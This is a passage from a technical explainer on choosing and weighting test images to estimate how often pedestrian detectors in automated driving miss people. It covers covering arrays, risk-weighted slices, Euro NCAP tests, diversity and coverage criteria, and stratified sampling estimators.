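| 2 | night | fully visible | bright | dry |
| 3 | day | partly hidden | bright | dry |
| 4 | day | fully visible | dark | dry |
| 5 | day | fully visible | bright | wet |

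Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. For example, night and wet appear together in frame 1, night and dry in frame 2, day and dry in frames 3 and 4, and day and wet in frame 5. Across the six pairs of columns, the array covers all 24 pairs of values. The saving in frames grows with the number of conditions, and six frames are enough for ten two-valued conditions.

This array contains only 20 of the 32 possible triples of conditions. It omits a partly hidden pedestrian on a dry night, although most nights in many cities are dry. An array of strength three would include this case and needs eight frames. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) points out that a fault may still require a combination of more conditions than the array covers, so testers usually use covering arrays alongside other methods,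 such as random testing.

The array's guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the conditions. If time and road form a single condition with four values, such as "wet night", then covering every pairing of that condition with clothing also covers every triple of time, road and clothing. Treating time and road as separate conditions takes fewer frames but guarantees less coverage. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about systems that answer questions about images, where testers vary both the image and the question. It judges reduced sets of tests by the failures they expose, because a set with high coverage can still be poor at detecting defects.

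Covering arrays come from fields where the tester can set every condition. With a pool of recorded images, the tester can only look for a frame that fits each row of the array, and some rows may have none. Experts can shorten the list of combinations beforehand. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), one group did this, and another ranked the influences on a lane detector and covered the most important ones. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* is more cautious and removes a combination only if it is provably impossible or harmless.

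### Why one clean image proves little

If the detector finds the pedestrian in all five frames, the tester can report that it handled every pair of conditions at least once. However, 18 of the 24 pairs in the array appear in only one frame. If the detector misses no pedestrians in n frames drawn at random from a slice, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate in that slice is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With one frame, the bound is 95%, because a detector that misses 19 out of 20 pedestrians would still pass one time in twenty. Two frames lower the bound to 78%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%.

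The tester could label 299 frames for each row, or 1,495 in all. But the frames with partly hidden pedestrians at night would all show wet roads and dark clothing, so the 1% bound would apply only to that combination of conditions.

A failed frame is much more informative than a clean one, because a single miss proves that the detector can fail in those conditions. Covering arrays are therefore useful for finding failures that involve combinations nobody would have thought to try. But if the detector fails on frame 1, the engineer has to test more frames to learn whether the darkness, the obstruction, the clothing or the wet road was responsible.

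### RISC: choosing 200 frames by risk

A tester can label mostly images from the slices where a miss seems most likely or most harmful. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026), of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a way to do this and tries it on pedestrian detection. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage.

He first asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest 15 to 25 risky conditions for detecting pedestrians in German cities, and then cut the list by hand to those that simple signals could identify. A slice for pedestrian crossings dropped out because no available signal was reliable enough. Each remaining slice received a weight according to the rule

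weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity and exposure are the usual two factors of risk, and detectability is low when the detector is likely to struggle. Overreliance is the danger that good average results make people trust the system too much. The weights are engineering judgements, and the frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of all slices to which it belongs:

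r(x) = w_1 z_1(x) + w_2 z_2(x) + … + w_K z_K(x)

Here z_i(x) is 1 if frame x has the tag for slice i and 0 otherwise. The protocol also allows a term for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between two detectors. The tester ranks the pool by score and labels the top frames.

For the trial, Hüger took 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a driving dataset that already has pedestrian labels. The detector was YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a widely used design. He compared the 200 highest-scoring frames with 200 random frames and 200 chosen by a simple rule that imitates a person picking obviously difficult frames. The table converts his percentages into frame counts.

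| Slice | Weight | In the pool | Random 200 | Simple rule | Top 200 by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Night | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |

His main measure, the critical failure discovery rate, was 34.0% for the random frames, 35.0% for the simple rule and 98.5% for the frames with the highest risk. Most of this roughly threefold difference follows from the definition of the measure. A frame counts only if it belongs to a risk slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no slice, so a random selection of 200 contains about 73 frames that can count. Even if the detector had missed someone in all of them, random selection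 would have scored only about 37%. The actual score of 34.0%, or 68 frames, is over nine tenths of that maximum. The frames with the highest risk all lie inside slices, so they could reach 100%.

A second measure multiplies each such failure by the frame's risk score. On this measure, the top 200 frames reached 27.81%, against 7.56% for the random frames. Because the top 200 were selected by that same score, a large difference was again almost certain.

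The detector also failed too often to test how well the method finds rare failures. It missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random frames. In the top 200, the 166 frames with the tag for small pedestrians contained 2,210 labelled pedestrians, about 13 each, and the detector missed 1,912 of them. A detector that misses six out of seven pedestrians will miss at least one in almost any frame with that many people. Hüger counted every missed pedestrian, near or far, so many of these failures might make no difference to how a car should drive.

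Surprisingly, the miss rate was lower in the frames chosen for their difficulty, at 87.3%. Hüger explains that these frames contained more pedestrians and that the detector had reported at least one person in more of them. This resulted from the tags, because the three slices for vehicles, small pedestrians and crowds all rely on the detector's boxes, so a frame in which it reported nobody could not enter any of them. The selection therefore favoured frames where the detector had at least partly succeeded, and the pedestrians it overlooked completely were more likely to be in the frames left out.

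Without quotas, selection by score left out all three glare frames, which the simple rule had included. A frame with glare alone scores 0.11, while 249 frames scored at least 0.15 for a small pedestrian, and there were only 200 places. Hüger says he gave glare and blur low weights partly because they were rare in this pool, but night was rarer and has the second-highest weight. How often a condition appears in 1,000 recorded frames is also a poor measure of how much it matters on the road.

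Hüger acknowledges most of these limits. He warns that his discovery rate does not measure general performance, that the tags are approximate and partly tied to the detector under test, and that the results provide little evidence about night and glare. He wants future versions to add random control frames and a quota for each slice. His reporting rule is to publish the measured result for every slice and state where there were too few frames to support a conclusion, which seems sound whatever one thinks of the trial.

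Choosing images by slice gives a large gain in the example pool only because the tag works independently of the detector and the failures are concentrated in the slice. To show a similar gain in practice, a trial would need to use a detector that rarely fails and count every critical failure found, including those outside the slices.

### Claims about many slices at once

Quotas require many labels when there are many slices. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 30 slices, with 95% confidence for each, the tester needs 30 × 299 = 8,970 labelled frames with no failures, which is about nine weeks' work for one person. Counting a frame towards several slices may reduce the total, but the frames counted towards each slice must be representative of it. For example, a sample of only rainy nights does not represent rain or night in general.

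Each of the 30 bounds has a 5% chance of error. If the detector's failure rate were exactly 1% in every slice, one or two slices would still produce a clean sample on average. The chance of at least one clean sample is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. A carmaker that allowed the system to operate wherever the sample was clean would probably allow it in at least one slice where the failure rate was no better than the limit.

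The usual remedy, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, is to divide the permitted error among the claims. With 0.05/30 for each slice, the number of clean labels rises to

ln(0.05/30) / ln(0.99) ≈ 637

per slice, or 19,110 in all. All the bounds that the tester reports then hold together with at least 95% confidence, whichever slices turn out clean. Doubling the labels is a moderate price for 30 joint claims, but it makes each slice harder to pass. If the true failure rate is 0.1% everywhere, about 22 of the 30 slices come out clean with 299 labels each, and only about 16 with 637.

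The tester can avoid the correction by making a single claim, that the failure rate is below 1% in every slice, and withdrawing it if the detector fails on any labelled frame. A slice with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of producing 299 frames without a failure, so the 8,970 labels are enough. However, hardly any detector will pass. One with a failure rate of 0.1% in every slice has about one chance in 8,000 of getting through all 8,970 frames without a failure, and even at 0.01% the chance is only 41%.

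### Pedestrian dummies on a test track

Official testers of automatic emergency braking also choose their cases by hazard, but they test a whole car instead of using a set of images. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers in Europe, sets out its current procedure in version 1.2 of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (July 2026). A car drives towards an adult or child dummy with moving limbs, and the laboratory records whether the car brakes in time and, if not, how fast it hits the dummy.

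The protocol has five pedestrian scenarios: an adult running across the road from the far side, an adult walking across from the near side, a child running out from behind an obstruction, an adult walking along the road ahead of the car, and an adult crossing a side street that the car is turning into. All except the turning scenario take place both by day and by night, according to MathWorks, a software company that offers simulated versions of the tests.

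Each scenario has a standard range of cases and an extended range with other speeds and points of impact. Robustness layers add further variations. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes one in which an adult crosses from the near side at 8 km/h and the car would hit them a quarter of the way across its front.

Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, explain why Euro NCAP added these variations. Cars tuned to a few fixed cases could score well and still perform poorly after small, realistic changes. In trials with four cars, some reacted much less effectively when the testers placed traffic cones along the road, parked a car nearby or partly hid the pedestrian. About 80% of the score still comes from the standard range, and roughly 10% each from the extended range and the robustness layers.

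Manufacturers predict how their car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection of the standard cases. For each scenario, it also randomly picks one layer that varies how the dummy moves or how the driver handles the car. This makes it risky for a manufacturer to prepare for only a few known cases or to exaggerate the car's predicted performance. However, the random selection covers only the cases in the protocol and does not measure how often each occurs in traffic.

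A good score shows that the sensors, software and brakes worked together in the cases tested, which no set of labelled images can show. But the score provides almost no evidence about rare misses. A car that overlooked one pedestrian in a thousand would have a 95% chance of completing 50 runs without overlooking anyone. The dummies are also standardised so that different laboratories can repeat the tests, whereas real pedestrians vary in shape, clothing and posture.

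For changes that affect what the sensors perceive, such as rain, fog, low sun or unusual clothing, Euro NCAP relies mainly on manufacturers' data, though it may order track tests for some, including clutter, obstructions and headlamp glare. Palao and colleagues say that manufacturers must document their datasets, methods and the conditions covered, and that some loss of performance is acceptable as long as the function remains available. Any estimate of how often a car misses a pedestrian in fog therefore depends on evidence the manufacturer selected, and a high score in the track scenarios cannot make up for a poor choice of images.

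## Choosing test images for diversity

Slices and quotas only help with hazards that somebody has thought of and can tag, but a tester can choose images for diversity without a list of hazards. A program compares all the images in the pool and picks a set that differ as much as possible for people to label. This is meant to avoid labelling fifty views of the same empty junction. Testers hope that images that look different also make the detector fail in different ways.

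### From images to feature vectors

To let the program compare images by content, testers run each image through an encoder, a neural network already trained on a large image collection. They record the activations (the outputs of the network's artificial neurons) at one of its later layers. These activations form the image's feature vector, and the distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their vectors. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison because moving the camera slightly changes many of them while the scene stays the same.

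Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used the VGG-16 encoder, which gives 512 features per image. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 so that features with large values wouldn't dominate the distances. The encoder needs no labels for the pool and works independently of the network under test, so it avoids the problem with tags that rely on the detector's own boxes.

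### Picking images that are far apart

The most direct method is k-centre selection. It looks for k images such that the largest distance from any image in the pool to its nearest pick, called the covering radius, is as small as possible. Finding the best set takes too long for a large pool, so testers use a simple procedure that comes close:

1. Pick any image.
2. For every other image, calculate the distance to its nearest pick.
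3. Pick the image for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label budget runs out.

Suppose seven images have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 20, and the tester can label three. Starting from 0, the procedure picks 20 and then 10. The covering radius is 3, the distance from the image at 3 to its nearest pick, 0. The smallest possible radius is 2, which the tester could get by picking 2, 10 and 20.

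The procedure's radius is at most twice the smallest possible with k picks. If it stops with radius r, its k picks and the image furthest from them make k + 1 images that are all at least r apart. For any choice of k picks, at least two of these images share the same nearest pick. Since the two are at least r apart, one of them is at least r/2 from that pick, so no choice can have a radius below r/2.

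In the seven-image example, the procedure picked the isolated image at 20 straight after the starting image. It always favours images that are unlike the rest. In a pool of driving images, these could show a snowstorm or an overturned lorry, but they could also be frames with dirt on the lens.

Geometric diversity scores a whole set of images at once. The tester writes the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix V and calculates

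G = det(V Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors span. Two images with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second vector is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is closer in direction to the first, the score is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and two identical images score 0. The tester looks for a set with a high score, for example by adding images one at a time. A single duplicate reduces the whole set's score to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates before searching. Any set with more images than features also scores zero, so 512 features are too few for comparing sets of 1,000 images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest using an encoder layer with enough features.

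A simpler score combines the standard deviations of all the features, but it can be higher for a less diverse set. Four images with feature values of 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, while four evenly spread images at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 have one of only 3.7. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared the two scores on sets of 100 images that contained between one and ten classes of object. Geometric diversity rose with every added class, while the standard deviation score tended to rise but occasionally dipped.

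In a third approach, clustering, a program sorts the pool into groups of similar images, and the tester labels one or more from each group. Some versions pick the images that minimise the sum of the distances from every image to its nearest pick, whereas k-centre selection minimises the largest of these distances. The difference matters for rare failures because a method that minimises the sum will readily leave out one odd frame, which hardly affects a sum over a million frames.

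### What covering the pool can guarantee

Under one assumption, a well-spread sample supports a claim about every image in the pool. Let e(x) be the detector's error on image x on a continuous scale, such as the distance in pixels between the true box and the reported one. The assumption is that the error changes slowly as the features change:

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between two images, and L is the most the error can change per unit of distance. If the covering radius is r, every image x has a labelled neighbour s at a distance of at most r, so

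e(x) ≤ e(s) + L × r

If L is 2 pixels per unit and r is 3 units, a detector whose worst error on the labelled images is 10 pixels has an error of at most 16 pixels on any image in the pool. A random sample can't support such a claim, because its upper bound always allows for a small share of bad images. The covering argument also gives the average error over the pool to within L × r, if the tester counts each labelled image once for every pool image it is nearest to.

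L is unknown. The tester can compare labelled images in pairs, but the steepest change between any two gives only a lower bound on L.

The argument fails in a more basic way when the error is either 0 or 1, as it is for a detector that either finds a pedestrian or misses them. If the detector finds the pedestrian in one image and misses them in another at a distance of 0.1, L is at least 10. With a covering radius r of 3, the upper bound on the error for an unlabelled image is then at least 30 if the detector succeeded on its neighbour, which is no help because the error cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only when r is smaller than the distance between any two images with different outcomes. That distance can be extremely small, because at a confidence threshold of 0.5, a tiny change that lowers a box's score from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a detection into a miss.

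The tester could instead let e(x) be the probability of a miss among images much like x, which may well change slowly with x. But one label is not enough to estimate a probability. If the detector misses one pedestrian in five in some neighbourhood of similar images, a random frame from it will still show no miss 80% of the time. Showing that the miss rate in one neighbourhood is below 5% takes 59 labels with no misses, so a budget of 1,000 labels covers only 16 neighbourhoods.

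The encoder can also place a dangerous image very close to a harmless one. Its features summarise the whole image, and a pedestrian measuring 20 by 50 pixels fills only about 0.05% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. A frame with this pedestrian and the same frame without them will probably have almost identical features, while two views of an empty road, one in sunshine and one in rain, may be far apart. If k-centre selection picks the frame without the pedestrian, it treats the frame with the pedestrian as covered. Taking the features from the detector under test may not solve this, because a pedestrian the detector misses may barely change them.

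The benefit of choosing for diversity in the example pool of a million frames therefore depends on the encoder. If the features separate partly hidden pedestrians at night so well that 100 of the 1,000 picks show one, the tester can expect about five critical failures from those 100, compared with 0.6 from a random sample of 1,000. If the features mainly reflect darkness, the picks will include many night frames but won't favour those with a partly hidden pedestrian.

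### The average of a spread-out sample

A sample chosen for diversity has a far larger share of unusual images than the pool does, so its plain average is misleading. Suppose a program sorts a pool into ten clusters, where one holds 90% of the frames and the other nine share the rest equally. If the tester labels 100 frames from each cluster, 900 of the 1,000 labelled frames come from clusters that hold only 10% of the pool.

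| Part of the pool | Share of frames | Failure rate | Labels | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster | 90% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Nine rare clusters | 10% | 20% | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 100% | 2.9% | 1,000 | 181 |

The sample has a failure rate of 18.1%, more than six times the true rate of 2.9%. An engineer looking for failures will be pleased with it, since a random sample of 1,000 frames would contain only about 29. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to weight each cluster's result by the cluster's share of the pool:

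0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.9%

This weighting removes the bias if the tester drew the frames at random within each cluster, but the estimate is still imprecise. The large cluster contains nine tenths of the pool but received only a tenth of the labels, so one failure more or less among its 100 labelled frames moves the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.91 points, compared with 0.53 points for a plain random sample of the same size. The clustered sample therefore finds six times as many failures but estimates their frequency less precisely. With a single label per cluster, the estimate would be almost worthless, because one failure in the large cluster would push it above 90%.

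Weighting also can't correct for a biased choice within a cluster. Some methods label the frames nearest to a cluster's centre because they are the most typical. If the failures in the large cluster are all near its edge, these frames will include none of them, and the weighted estimate falls to 2.0%. Labelling more frames from the centre doesn't help. Weighting can't correct for a pool that differs from the operational distribution either, since it only restores the pool's proportions.

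K-centre selection has a similar problem. Once the tester has picked the first image, the distances determine all the others, so the sample is not random and the exact binomial bounds do not apply. To get both spread and a valid estimate, the tester can use the k-centre picks only to divide the pool into groups, assigning every frame to its nearest pick, and then draw frames for labelling at random within each group. Each group needs at least one label, and preferably many more, which limits the number of groups.

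### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen threshold. A finer version divides each neuron's range of activations into sections and counts how many the test images reach. Both measure how much of the network the test has exercised, rather than how much the images differ from one another.

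*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such tests. The methods assume that higher coverage makes a test more likely to expose errors, but the review lists the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. One reason to doubt the assumption is that a few images are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out. Unlike a line of ordinary code, which has a defined function, a neuron that has been active once may behave quite differently in combination with others.

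In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticised Neural Coverage, one of the more advanced criteria, and the way its developers had evaluated it. Neural Coverage has no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' activations vary and how they vary together, so adding tests can lower the score. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more images with +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The developers had tried to prevent this by ignoring images that did not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The network's last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score reflected little of what happened in the other layers.

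Kim and colleagues' objection to the evaluation applies more widely. The developers first ranked several test sets by diversity or by ability to reveal faults, then checked whether coverage gave the same ranking. Kim and colleagues argue that diversity, coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties. A set made up entirely of extreme cases could reveal many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested. Diversity also depends on how it is measured, because two images can look alike to a person and still produce very different activations.

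An experiment tested one of the assumed rankings on 101 faulty versions of a network, built to imitate developers' mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images, which the developers had considered weaker, exposed 46. A difference of two doesn't show that the altered set is better, but it doesn't support the assumed ranking either. The experiment measured neither average accuracy nor the discovery of rare failures, so it cannot show whether any coverage criterion would help find the rare cases in which a detector misses a pedestrian.

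### Do diverse images reveal more failures?

A 2021 study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues provides early evidence for diversity. They tested networks that classified small pictures of digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects. Because many wrong answers may have the same cause, they counted faults instead. A program grouped the misclassified images by their features and by their true and predicted classes, and each group counted as one fault. This gave 85 to 187 faults per network.

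To test whether images in the same group failed for a common reason, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. This suggests that images in the same group did tend to share a cause of failure.

They then drew 60 random sets of each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's diversity with the number of faults it contained. For four combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39. (A value of 1 would mean that the more diverse of two sets always contained more faults.) Most results for neuron coverage and related criteria were not statistically significant. The association with diversity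 is real but weak, and because all the sets were random, the study did not test whether selecting images for diversity works better. An earlier comparison by the same team found no significant link between diversity and the share of images that a network got wrong.

This study measured the variety of common failures. The networks misclassified 12–17% of the test images. The team excluded misclassified images that belonged to no group, which were 3–9% of the total, so it would have excluded a rare failure that resembles no other.

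Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They applied 15 selection methods to 13 networks in 30 settings, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, for a total of 1,640 scenarios. The tasks were recognising digits, predicting steering angles from road images, judging film reviews and detecting malicious Android apps. In many settings, half of the test data differed from the training data, for instance because it was blurred or noisy.

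The table shows each method's average results over all the settings in which it could run, with an average budget of 125 labels. The estimation error is the difference between accuracy on the selected set and on the full test set. The last column counts groups of similar wrong outputs.

| Method | Estimation error (percentage points) | Wrong outputs found | Kinds of fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
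| Random | 1.87 | 21.6 | 4.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.19 | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 15.46 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Distance-based surprise | 73.07 | 105.1 | 10.2 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing diverse images to estimate accuracy because doing so beat four existing methods designed for that purpose. However, they count random sampling among the methods that encourage diversity, and it had the lowest average error. Neuron coverage, another of their diversity methods, had an error of 20 points on the steering task. The results support geometric diversity as a reasonable substitute for random sampling on these tasks, but give little reason to prefer it. The main exception was a follow-up on film reviews with 500 to 1,000 labels, in which geometric diversity had an error of 0.44 points and random sampling 1.29.

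Geometric diversity also found hardly more wrong outputs than random sampling, and no more kinds of fault. The two results are connected because Zhang and colleagues used the plain accuracy on each selected set as the estimate, so a method could estimate accuracy well only if the model failed about as often on the selected set as on the full data. Distance-based surprise, by contrast, favours inputs whose activations lie close to training examples of the wrong class, and about 84% of the inputs it selected produced wrong outputs. This makes it excellent for finding failures but useless for estimating accuracy without a correction.

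The study measured average accuracy and counted wrong outputs, and it included no object detectors. Two of the digit-recognition settings had error rates between 1% and 1.4%, the closest the image classifiers came to rare failures. Geometric diversity found an average of 2.75 wrong outputs in one setting and 1.5 in the other, while random sampling found 1.0 and 1.75. These numbers are too small to show an advantage for either method. An estimation error of about two percentage points is more than thirty times the failure rate of the example pool, which is one frame in 1,700. A method can therefore rank near the top of this comparison and still be no use for estimating so low a rate.

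### Images on which models disagree

Diversity can also refer to how much models differ in their responses to the same image. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISCO* that this matters more than whether the images differ from one another, at least for predicting accuracy and ranking models. An image does not help to tell models apart if they all give the same answer to it.

DISCO starts with models whose accuracy on the full test set is known. For each image, it finds the highest probability that any of these models gives to each class, then adds up these probabilities. The sum is 1 if all the models are certain of the same class and 3 if they are certain of three different classes. DISCO keeps the images with the highest sums. To predict a new model's accuracy on the full set, a second program compares the new model's outputs on these images with those of the known models.

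The vision experiment used 400 image classifiers and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team built the predictor from the older classifiers and tested it on the newer ones, using 100 images each time.

| Choice of images | How accuracy was estimated | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Share of correct answers | 3.03 |
| Random | Predictor based on known models | 0.86 |
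| Most disagreement | Predictor based on known models | 0.63 |

With randomly chosen images, the predictor reduced the error from 3.03 to 0.86 points. Choosing images by disagreement reduced it further, to 0.63 points, so the predictor accounts for most of the improvement over plain random sampling. The predictor requires the full test results of many earlier models, which a tester with a new, unlabelled pool does not have. Rubinstein and colleagues also warn that its predictions may become less accurate for new kinds of model. Without the predictor, images chosen by disagreement would give a badly biased estimate, because models tend to differ on them.

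The experiment measured average accuracy and how well the method ranked the models. For rare failures, choosing images by model disagreement has the same weakness as using a second detector to search for misses. If all the known models miss a person half hidden behind a van, they agree, so the image gets a low score.

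## Sampling with known, unequal probabilities

A tester who favours suspicious images can still estimate the overall failure rate without bias, provided every image in the pool has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The tester can correct for the preference afterwards by giving less weight to images that were more likely to be selected. Always picking the images on which models disagree most doesn't allow this correction, because the other images have no chance of selection.

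### How weighting removes the bias

The simplest design divides the pool into parts that don't overlap, called strata, and draws frames at random within each. A slice and everything outside it make two strata. If stratum h holds N_h of the pool's N frames, and a share p̂_h of its labelled frames contain a failure, the stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) × p̂_h

The chance of selection can also differ from frame to frame. Suppose a program gives every frame a suspicion score and the tester draws n frames one at a time, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Frame i has sampling probability π_i at each draw, and these probabilities add up to 1. Let z_i be 1 if frame i contains a critical failure and 0 if it doesn't. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, named after two statisticians, is

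p̂ = (1/n) Σ z_i / (N π_i)

where the sum runs over the frames drawn. The factor 1/(N π_i) is the importance weight. It equals 1 under random sampling, where π_i is 1/N, and 0.1 for a frame that comes up ten times as often as it would at random.

To see that the estimator is right on average, take a single draw. Its expected value is the sum, over all frames in the pool, of each frame's probability times what it would contribute:

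Σ π_i × z_i / (N π_i) = (1/N) Σ z_i

The probabilities cancel, leaving the failure rate, which is the share of frames that contain a failure. Averaging n such draws doesn't change the expected value. This result holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as every failing frame has a nonzero probability, because the sum leaves out any frame with probability zero.

An estimator can be right on average and still give poor estimates. In a pool of four frames with one failure, the true failure rate is 25%. If the failing frame has a sampling probability of 0.7, a single draw gives an estimate of 1/(4 × 0.7), or 36%, seven times out of ten and zero otherwise. If its probability is only 0.1, a single draw gives an impossible 250% one time in ten and zero otherwise. Both designs average 25%, but the second never gives a useful estimate.

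Testers who never label the same frame twice use the closely related Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each failure by the frame's chance of being in the sample at all. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) also describes the Hájek estimator, which divides the weighted failures by the sum of the weights. This estimate can't exceed 100% and varies less when the chances are very unequal, but it has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of draws grows. With only one draw from the four-frame pool, where the failing frame has a 0.1 probability of being drawn, the estimate would be 100% one time in ten and 0% otherwise, so it would average 10% instead of 25%.

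### 800 labels in the slice and 200 outside

In the example pool, the night slice has 500 critical failures in 10,000 frames, and the other 990,000 frames have 99. Suppose a perfect tag separates the two parts and the tester uses 800 of 1,000 labels on the night slice.

A typical sample contains 40 failures from the slice, so the tester estimates the slice's miss rate at about 5%, ± 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The 200 frames from outside the slice contain no failures in 98 out of 100 runs. The stratified estimate is then 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.05%, close to the true 0.06%.

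The guarantee is much worse than the estimate. For the 99% of the pool outside the slice, 200 clean frames give a 95% upper bound of 1.49% on the failure rate. Adding the slice's contribution gives an overall upper bound of about 1.5%, or 1.6% if the tester allows for error in both parts at once. Although the tester has found 40 failures, this overall bound is about five times the 0.30% that a clean random sample of 1,000 frames would support.

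An unlucky sample can also make the estimate far too high. If one of the 200 outside frames contains a failure, it stands for 4,950 frames and raises the estimate by 0.495 percentage points, to about nine times the true rate.

The effective sample size, calculated from the weights, gives a rough warning of this. A common measure of it is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the slice frames have a weight of 1/80 and the others 4.95, which gives 204. For failures unrelated to the slice, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 204 random ones.

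### Neyman allocation

If the aim is a precise estimate of the overall rate, there is a best way to divide the labels. With n_h labels in stratum h, the variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ (N_h / N)² × S_h² / n_h

where S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum. For failures at rate p_h, this is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). One more label in a stratum reduces the variance by roughly (N_h/N)² S_h²/n_h². The division is best when an extra label would help equally everywhere, since otherwise the tester could gain by moving one. That happens when n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and it is known as Neyman allocation.

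In the example pool, N_h × S_h is about 2,180 for the slice and 9,900 for the rest, so the slice should get 18% of the labels. The table compares this split with others. Its last column gives the upper bound on the failure rate outside the slice if the labelled frames from there contain no failures.

| Labels in slice / outside | Failures expected | Standard error, slice miss rate (points) | Standard error, overall rate (points) | Upper bound outside |
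|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 990 (proportional) | 0.6 | 6.9 | 0.076 | 0.30% |
| 180 / 820 (Neyman) | 9 | 1.6 | 0.038 | 0.36% |
| 500 / 500 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.60% |
| 800 / 200 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.070 | 1.49% |
| 950 / 50 | 48 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 5.8% |

A plain random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.077 points for the overall rate. Neyman allocation halves this error, which would take about 4,100 labels with random sampling. The design with 800 labels in the slice hardly improves on random sampling, and with fewer than about 165 labels outside the slice, stratifying is worse than random sampling.

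The best row depends on the tester's purpose. An engineer collecting failures to repair the detector would spend every label in the slice, and someone estimating the slice's miss rate would spend most of them there. The Neyman row is best for estimating the overall miss rate. A tester who needs a guarantee about the whole pool should stay close to random sampling. The even split is a reasonable compromise for a tester who wants both failures and an overall estimate, because it finds nearly three times as many failures as the Neyman design with a standard error only a fifth larger.

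The slice has 500 times the failure rate of the other frames but gets less than a fifth of the labels. Each slice frame is still about 22 times as likely to be sampled as a frame outside the slice, which is roughly the square root of 500. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) gives the same rule for individual images, where the ideal sampling probability is proportional to the square root of each image's contribution to the variance. Several testing methods instead draw frames in direct proportion to their predicted failure rate, which finds more failures but estimates the overall failure rate less precisely.

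The tester doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but can get rough values from earlier versions of the detector or a small pilot sample. If these values are wrong, the estimate is still unbiased but can be very imprecise. This would happen if the tester wrongly believed that the detector almost never failed outside the slice and chose the last row of the table.

An imperfect tag doesn't cause bias either, as long as the tester uses "tagged" and "untagged" as the strata and labels frames from both. The sizes of these strata are known exactly, even where the tag is wrong about what a frame shows. Suppose the tag marks 8,000 of the slice's 10,000 frames, which fail at the usual 5% rate, and 12,000 frames from outside the slice. Neyman allocation then gives a standard error of 0.053 percentage points for the overall rate, so this rather poor tag still provides more than half of the gain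 from a perfect one.

### Failures that look safe

The more serious danger is failures that the design is very unlikely to sample. Suppose the tester draws frames by suspicion score, with 80% of the draws going to the slice, and the 99 failures elsewhere look so safe that each is only one-fiftieth as likely to be drawn as in a random sample.

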